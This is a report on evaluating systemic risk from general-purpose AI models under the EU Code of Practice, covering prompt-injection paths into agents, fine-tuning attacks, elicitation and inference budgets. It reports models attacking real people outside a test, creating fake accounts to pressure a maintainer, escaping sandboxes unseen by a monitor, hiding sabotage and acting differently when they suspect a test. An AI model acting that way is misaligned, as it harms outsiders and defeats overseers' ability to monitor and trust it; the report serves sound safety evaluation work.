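This scenario falls under cyber offence. Larch's trained refusals might not help, because adding a line to a script is routine work. The provider can still block this path in its own product by requiring separate approval for any change to the update script or by giving the agent a key that doesn't permit changes to it.

The customer-service assistant has access to account data, can send email and keeps shared notes on common questions. If an attacker tricks it into disclosing one customer's data, the harm is serious but not systemic. An attack could cause systemic harm if hundreds of banks use the same product. For example, an attacker could send each bank a complaint with a hidden instruction to add to the notes that withdrawals will stop on Friday. The assistants would repeat this to everyone who asked about their savings, customers would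 rush to withdraw their money, and some banks would run short of cash.

This would be harmful manipulation of a large population. It depends on whether one customer's message can change the notes the assistant uses for all the others. The firm that built the assistant knows this, but the provider of Larch may not. The provider can ask the firm. If it gets no answer, it should assume the notes are shared and record this among the assumptions about integration that its Model Report must explain.

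The provider doesn't know what clients will build on the reseller's platform, but it knows that the platform offers Larch alongside servers, storage and network access, in whatever quantity a client can pay for. A criminal group could open ten accounts under different company names, connect Larch to scanning tools, and split an attack on hospital networks into small jobs that each look like ordinary maintenance. A filter that checks one request at a time would process only fragments of the attack. To stop it, someone has to check who the clients are or notice the pattern across accounts, and the reseller is the one who deals with the clients.

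Writing the paths down shows which facts are missing before any testing begins. For the coding agent, the provider can look up most of them in its own product. For the assistant it has to ask a client, and for the platform it needs the reseller's cooperation. The method finds only dangers that somebody has thought of, so the Code also requires some open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour.

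### When a downstream firm retrains the model

Many firms also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. A bank might do this to teach the model the bank's products and tone. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove trained refusals, whether or not the firm intends it. The Code therefore requires safeguards that can withstand "fine-tuning attacks".

Building a model into a product does not normally make a firm the model's provider. But if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market, another firm that builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU becomes the provider.

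Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a firm that changes the model itself becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the firm used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

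Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would have taken about 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^19, which is less than one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

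The European Commission reasonably expects a model modified with a third of the original training compute to differ significantly from the original, but a model modified with less may not be as safe as the original. A small amount of training may be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, which changes its risk far more than its general ability. The guidelines leave room to treat a firm that does this as a provider, because the compute figure is only indicative. In its answers to common questions, however, the Commission describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition and notes that most fine-tuning will fall below it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also don't settle whether several smaller modifications by the same firm add up.

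In practice, the original provider will usually be the only company with a duty to assess the systemic risk of fine-tuned versions. How well it can do so depends on how others access the model. Some providers run the fine-tuning themselves, using examples that clients send through an API. They keep the weights, can inspect the examples and can leave their filters in place. They may even count as having modified the model themselves, since the Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. A provider that publishes the weights has to assume before release that someone will train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

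### When many products depend on one model

Harm can also start without an attacker or a careless firm, when an ordinary fault in a model appears at once in every product that uses it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading model with a consistent bias, which would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The paper also describes how several models may fail together because their developers trained them on similar data. In that case, a company that switches to another developer's model is less protected than it thinks.

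Adding more products does not average out the errors they share. Suppose *n* products each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two products have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and with 1,000 products the variance falls to a thousandth of σ². If a shared model raises ρ to 0.2, the variance never falls below a fifth of σ², however many products there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for the average loss in the worst cases and conclude that only prevention or less reliance on the shared model can lower this minimum. Their numbers are illustrative, and applying the result to real products requires knowing how strongly the products' errors are correlated.

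The evidence for actual cascades is weaker. In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulated the failure of AI suppliers in an artificial system of 60 suppliers and 220 banks, where the largest supplier served 194 of the banks. Failures that began at the most critical suppliers caused about 8.3 times the average loss of those that began at mid-level ones, although the top suppliers were only about 3.1 times as critical. This shows that losses can grow faster than a supplier's criticality, but it isn't evidence that they do so in practice, because Leytes built both the concentration and the contagion into the model. Leytes also warns against reading the figures as a forecast.

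In one real case, a leading model disappeared from every product at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5 because of the bypass that Amazon had found. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, with the cloud platforms to follow. Few products can have depended on such a new model, but the same interruption a year later could have been much worse. Anthropic's API now offers an automatic switch to another model, but only a safety refusal triggers it, so it would not help in such a case. If the model is overloaded or the server fails, the client's software receives an error and has to find a replacement itself.

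An outage like this is not one of the Code's four specified risks, but providers must also look for other risks, and the examples they must consider include risks to critical sectors and infrastructure. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act is wrong to focus on the most advanced models when addressing such risks. Its heavier duties apply only to those models, so a smaller one built into hospital or payment systems may escape them. For models that the Act does cover, the number of users in the catalogue includes people who reach the model through another company's product. A provider can count its own API clients, but it needs their help to find out how many people or hospitals depend on each one.

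## Testing the model in the conditions of its expected use

A written path to harm is only a hypothesis. It lists what a coding agent can reach and what an attacker would want from it, but evaluators have to test the model to find out whether it follows a hidden instruction, and how often.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out the most a model can do in a test. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code) requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to keep two kinds of error small. One is under-elicitation, where poor prompts or missing tools make a model look less capable than it is. The other is deception by the model, such as sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. The appendix suggests adjusting the inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts.

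It also sets two minimum requirements. Evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group with experienced programmers, the evaluators must write scaffolding as good as the group's and try as many prompts. They must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

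A provider whose model could be misused by criminals and also deployed as a bank's assistant needs a separate test for each scenario, because the two can require opposite set-ups. Criminals remove every safeguard they can, so a misuse test usually needs a version of the model with few safeguards. Leaving refusals and filters in place would understate what the criminals could do. The bank's assistant runs with those safeguards on, so testing it without them would overstate how often it goes wrong.

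It is hardest for evaluators to match what misusers can do with a model when the provider publishes the weights. The evaluators may have a few weeks, while people who download the model have years and can share every improvement, so the safety margin has to account for that difference.

The lighter tests between full assessments don't have to meet these standards. A provider that gives its model a new tool may therefore run only a quick automated test, unless the change is serious enough to require a full assessment.

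### From a scenario to a test

In the coding-agent scenario for the imaginary model Larch, hidden instructions in a package manual lead the agent to add a malicious line to the update script. To test whether Larch would do this, an evaluator builds a copy of the developer's environment on isolated machines, with a bug for the agent to fix and a package whose manual contains the hidden instructions.

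The evaluator gives the agent the same file access, command line and package installer it will have in the product. The evaluator might first run the test with a key that allows changes to the update script, then repeat it with a key that has narrower permissions. The evaluator also chooses which safeguards to switch on. Finally, the evaluator needs a baseline for the result. Here the previous model in the same agent would do, because the provider wants to know whether Larch makes the attack more likely to succeed. In a weapons scenario, a better baseline is people of similar skill who work without the model, since the question under the Code is whether the model makes weapons significantly easier to obtain.

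The evaluator then compares three configurations. The bare model receives the bug and the manual in a chat window. The integrated model has the tools but no safeguards beyond its trained refusals. The third configuration adds the product's safeguards, such as a filter and an approval step. Suppose the evaluator runs each one 200 times and counts how often the malicious line ends up in the accepted change:

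| Configuration | Runs with the malicious line | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 10 | 5% |
| Integrated model | 40 | 20% |
| Integrated model with safeguards | 8 | 4% |

In this example, integration raises the rate from 5% to 20%, and the safeguards then lower it to 4%. A provider that tested only the bare model and the finished product would see 5% and 4%, and might conclude that integration makes little difference. A client that builds its own agent on the API without an approval step would get a rate closer to 20%.

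Under Appendix 3.3, the more the case for accepting a risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test that safeguard, including against people who try to defeat it. In this example, the evaluators should therefore test many versions of the hidden instruction, such as one written as a routine maintenance note that a tired developer would approve.

Even if an evaluator sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1.5% for 200 runs. If developers use the agent a million times a day and one use in a thousand involves such a package, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 15 compromised changes a day.

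A model can also appear safe because the test malfunctioned. If the package installer fails, for example, the agent never reads the manual and so never follows the instruction in it. The Code requires that evaluators have enough engineering support to inspect the results for software bugs and for refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

The provider has to repeat such comparisons for each new model, because the same tools or memory can help one model far more than another, as happened in Anthropic's card-game experiment.

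### Whether a test predicts behaviour in use

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if it measures what the evaluator meant to measure, which the test with the broken installer does not. It is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get a similar result. External validity is the hardest to establish because the result must also hold outside the test, in products and among people the evaluator has never seen.

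A test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how difficult it is to test models in the conditions of their expected use. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to get a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

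AISI counted 19 such actions, and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as attributing 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one out-of-bounds run among the 79 with other models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

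iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI as saying that the conditions do not reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially. That is a fair caution about the frequency of such behaviour. But Mythos 5 goes to cyber defenders without Fable 5's classifiers, so a hard security task with the filters off is closer to its expected use than to that of Fable 5.

Models have also reached real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. The searches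 covered Anthropic's own tests and training, so they can't show how often clients' agents do something similar.

### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for AISI why the model had attacked an outsider during an exercise. It had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the test. The researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the model.

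When the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model to process, software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

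Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds when the researchers added about four pieces of evidence, but it still attacked in every run when they added all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model had the same information each time, so ignorance can't explain the gap between its answers and its actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

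A safety test made up of chat questions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look safer as an agent than it was. In the chat, the researchers asked for a judgement rather than for help with an attack, so the experiment does not quite compare refusals. It also covers only security exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a client would normally put such limits in its instructions to the model, whereas here they were in a summary of earlier work.

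Refusal rates in agent tasks can mislead too. In a later experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its safeguards, refused in 64% of all runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded in 45% of attempts without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there. The 16% figure is the better guide for a product that stops at the first refusal, but 45% is better if a client can keep asking until the model complies.

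### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the July incident was a fluke. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked for the reason in its reasoning text.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
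|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

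Each exercise started from a summary of failed attempts, when the permitted routes had already proved difficult, so the 60% is not a forecast for ordinary use.

The reasons behind a rate matter as much as the rate itself. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because something blocked it. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not get an email address or open an account on a code-sharing site. Many companies give their agents both. A provider that tested a model without those accounts could report a low rate that no longer holds once a client connects the model to its email. This is why the Code calls for tool access equivalent to the expected use.

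Evaluators need to read the model's reasoning as well as its output to tell the two zeros apart. The Code lists access to this reasoning among the kinds of access they should have where appropriate. In AISI's April 2026 tests, models sometimes continued sabotage that had begun earlier in the task. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview did so, it reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. Someone who checked only the finished work could easily have missed the sabotage.

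### When the model recognises a test

The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. This ability can make a test overstate the danger, because the model may attack a target it believes is simulated when it would have spared a real person. It can also lead the test to understate the danger, since a model that recognises that someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

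Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% in the table may be too high. The share was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it stays within the limits it has been given, in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models did so much more often and attacked far less. They may have attacked less because they were better trained or because they were better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is correct.

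By December, the problem of models suspecting that they were being tested had grown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a provider runs such a test 100 times and sees no harmful behaviour. If all the runs are representative, the true rate of harmful behaviour is probably below 3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96 of the runs and behaves differently when it does, only the other four show how it behaves when it does not. Four runs without harmful behaviour are compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. Adding more runs of the same kind helps little, because the model would suspect a test in 96% of those too.

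This calculation assumes the worst about how suspicion affects the model's behaviour. A model can consider that it is in a test, dismiss the idea and carry on as before. Some models also say they are in a simulation when real clients are using them. If that were common, a suspicious model in a test would be fairly typical of the same model in use. A provider therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs.

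Evidence is limited on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

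Making tests more realistic solves part of the problem. AISI improved its test scaffolding until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in it from records of real use. When asked, however, the models could still identify alignment evaluations from the task itself. Real clients seldom give an agent a convenient opportunity for sabotage, so an evaluator who wants to see what the model does with one has to create it, which makes the situation look like a test.

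For now, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That description can be wrong, as in the July incident, where the "persona" was a real person. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, and a provider that relies on it should widen its safety margin.

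### What companies disclose about elicitation

Outsiders can judge a test only if they know how the company ran it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for one of their models. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry is "Not Mentioned". The other three had disclosed the following:

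| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute or repeated attempts | Cyber, weapons and alignment tests | Cyber and AI self-improvement tests | Cyber, deception and AI research tests |
| Tools | Cyber and weapons tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| Scaffolding | Cyber and weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, deception and AI research tests |
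| Improved prompts | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and cyber tests |
| Version trained not to refuse | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

The companies have since replaced these models, and a company may use a technique without mentioning it. Signatories of the Code also send the AI Office a Model Report, which can contain more than they publish. Still, the published information mostly concerns efforts to draw out dangerous abilities. It includes tools and scaffolding, but the comparison does not show whether these resembled the products that clients build. Readers can therefore learn something about how a company met the Code's requirement to match misusers, but very little about how it matched the expected use.

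Outside testers could fill some of that gap. The Code generally requires independent external evaluations as well as the provider's own, and bars the provider from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of those tests without the evaluators' permission. The AI Office is still working out who qualifies as an evaluator. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

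### What benchmark ratings leave out

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are much cheaper than building a copy of a product. They also have a formal role in the Code, which lets a provider skip the external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't add to the risk, and the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario. Equal scores are therefore not enough if the new model will run in an agent with access to payments and the old one only answered questions.

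In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built public ratings for the Code's four specified risks. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Each model received every item in its original form, in four versions with changed wording or framing, and in a version set in a simulated workplace, with invented documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. The ratings exclude the original items because models may have encountered them in training. The developers' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer, range from 17.9 for Mistral to 73.5 for Anthropic.

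When Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst response to an item, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points. This is a useful warning about averages, but it doesn't measure how much context matters. A model that responds safely 90% of the time, whatever the wording or setting, would give five safe responses to an item only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Its score would fall by 31 points, from 90 to 59, through chance alone. To isolate the effect of the setting, one would have to compare the workplace versions with the plain ones over repeated runs.

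Rewriting an item can also change what it measures. A human rater judged that 83% of the sampled rewrites kept the original harm. The share was lowest for manipulation, where the setting probably matters most because persuasion depends on who is talking to whom and for how long.

The ratings also depend on how much weight the user gives to capability. The combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where *s* is the safety score, *c* measures the model's general capability and *w* is the chosen weight. A capable model with *s* = 70 and *c* = 60 leads a weaker one with *s* = 50 and *c* = 20 by 70 to 50 when *w* is zero, but trails it by 53 to 63 when *w* is one half. Neither ranking is wrong, but a provider can't use this score to settle whether a risk is acceptable, because the result depends on the weight the user chooses.

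In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) supports using safety benchmarks to decide which models pose systemic risk, because general ability is a poor measure of danger. But he warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen interactions and that skilled attackers may get around them, so he also calls for human experts to attack the model and for monitoring after release. Benchmark scores also don't show how many people use a product, which accounts it can open or whether anyone approves its payments.

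Emmerson and colleagues don't present their ratings as a complete measure of systemic risk or of compliance with the law, but their readers may not notice this. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the ratings, 20 said they understood what a score represents, and only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

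## How much inference compute to test with

A test result also depends on how much computing power the evaluator lets the model use on each task. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, or word fragments, and end a run when it reaches a limit. A model that fails at 2.5 million tokens may be unable to do the task, or it may have needed more tokens to finish. A criminal using the model to break into a hospital network has no reason to stop at the evaluator's limit.

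### Three ways to spend more

One way to use more inference compute is to let a single attempt run longer. The model can write out more reasoning before it answers, and an agent can keep running commands, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. Another way is to start the same task from scratch many times and keep the best result. Attackers can also run many agents at once, on separate copies of a task or on different parts of it.

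Running agents in parallel saves time but not money. If one attempt takes 40 hours, 100 attempts in a row take more than five months. A hundred agents can complete the same attempts in 40 hours for about the same price.

The best way to use a compute budget depends on the task. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares several methods on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts did best, with a pass rate of 80%. Longer reasoning reached 60%, and a loop in which the model revised its work after feedback reached 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop reached 93%, independent attempts 78% and longer reasoning 73%. The loop's 15-point lead over independent attempts amounts to only about two tasks, but larger tests also found that the best method varies.

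In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (AISI, 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues split a fixed inference budget into ten shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, this raised the average share of solved tasks from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, where models write and run code to solve hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, so testing them with many short attempts can understate what they can do.

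### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% with 10 attempts, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. An evaluator who tries ten times will probably see no success, although an attacker with 500 attempts would very likely get one.

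The formula gives too high a figure when *p* is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt on one task in ten and no chance on the others. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at a randomly chosen task is only about 10%. Differences between tasks can be large. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied a method that samples several answers and keeps the one a checking program scores highest. With 64 answers per question, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer was correct. Evaluators should therefore estimate *p* separately for each task.

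Attempts at the same task can also affect one another. A defender who notices the first attack may close the gap before the second, in which case the formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success. The formula can underestimate that chance if the attacker learns from each failure.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. This is easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether they got into the system. A recipe for a pathogen gives no such signal, so its user may have to test it in a laboratory. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of being correct (*p* = 0.5%), and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Then 500 attempts produce on average 2.5 correct answers and about five wrong ones that pass the check, so about two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

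McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by telling the models in half of their runs whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised the share of tasks solved by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user without feedback, who would have to choose one answer, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right.

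### What larger budgets show about hacking ability

Most published measurements of how dangerous capabilities vary with token budget come from AISI and concern cyberattacks. In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which it and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

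AISI also estimates 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raises the estimate for the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than any task AISI tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the set is 12 hours and that only six tasks are eight hours or more. The direction of the effect is better supported, since one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

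The budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. A forecast based on small budgets could put that date too late.

AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for its trend because recent models succeed so often without the limit that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A fixed limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a provider that used the same limit to judge what an attacker could do would underestimate the risk.

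AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into over many steps. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the outcome, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the costs.

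| Model | Cyber range | Budget or cost per run | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Up to 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Not stated | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 completed runs |
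| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 |

The cheapest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost an estimated $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do after bypassing them, not what an ordinary client can do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a larger budget could not have raised its score, and for a model like this the cost of a success is more informative to an assessor than the success rate.

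### Whether the curves flatten

If a model's success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a success rate as flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens.

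On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps and probably had little room left to improve.

The gains from using more tokens vary more in other fields. Scores on FrontierMath rose by about 12 points on average between 1 million and 10 million tokens, although the test had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI also cites results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, which suggest that the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

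More compute may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on a set of hacking tasks rose with spending, but success at investigating an attack did not improve meaningfully. The defending agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the decisive clue. The comparison uses one benchmark for each side, so it is only a first indication.

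A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent set-up, and better software might let the model use the extra tokens. Token budgets can also be much larger than theirs. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

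The AISI posts and the paper by McFadyen and colleagues share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another. Irregular's separate tests show the same pattern for hacking. There is less evidence on other dangerous abilities, particularly in biological weapons work, where a model can't easily check its own work.

### Choosing a budget

An evaluator can start by estimating how much money the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario could spend. Suppose a criminal group has $10,000. At $10 per attempt, it can make 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the group is over 99% likely to succeed at least once.

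The same money buys very different amounts of compute from different models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a cyber range test of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 118 runs with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. More runs help little if the model can't complete the attack, so the evaluator also needs the cost per success.

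Irregular defines the cost per success as the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a 5-million-token run costs $1 and succeeds 0.5% of the time. The cost per success is then $200. If a 50-million-token run costs $10 and succeeds 8% of the time, the cost per success falls to $125. If a 200-million-token run costs $40 and succeeds 16% of the time, it rises to $250. An attacker who can choose among many targets should therefore use 50-million-token runs and start again after each failure.

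AISI suggests looking for this low point to avoid overspending on tests. The low point is a good guide to what ordinary criminals would do, but a state trying to break into one particular network may pay far more than the cheapest rate. For that scenario, the largest test budget should match what the state can afford.

The minimum token budget for a test depends on the length of the task. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, at least for hacking and software tasks. If a 20-hour attack takes 30 million tokens, a 100-hour attack might take 150 million. This estimate is only a starting point, because AISI's rule of thumb for a week of human work is billions of tokens. An attack that needs 150 million tokens in one run will not succeed in a thousand runs of 10 million tokens each.

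Evaluators also need many runs to show that 500 independent attempts would probably all fail. They have to establish that *p* is below about 0.14%, which takes around 2,200 runs without a success and costs about $22,000 at $10 per run. A large company can afford this for one task but may not want to repeat it for a hundred. Counting intermediate steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, shows progress well before the first complete success.

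Prices fall while the model is on the market. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, an attack that costs $13,000 today would cost $1,000 in a year.

This estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and it includes the switch to newer models, which can be cheaper to run because they need fewer tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful hacking runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same assumed price per token. The cost of running an unchanged model will probably fall more slowly. A provider that wants its assessment to hold for a year could test with 13 times today's plausible budget as a cautious upper figure.

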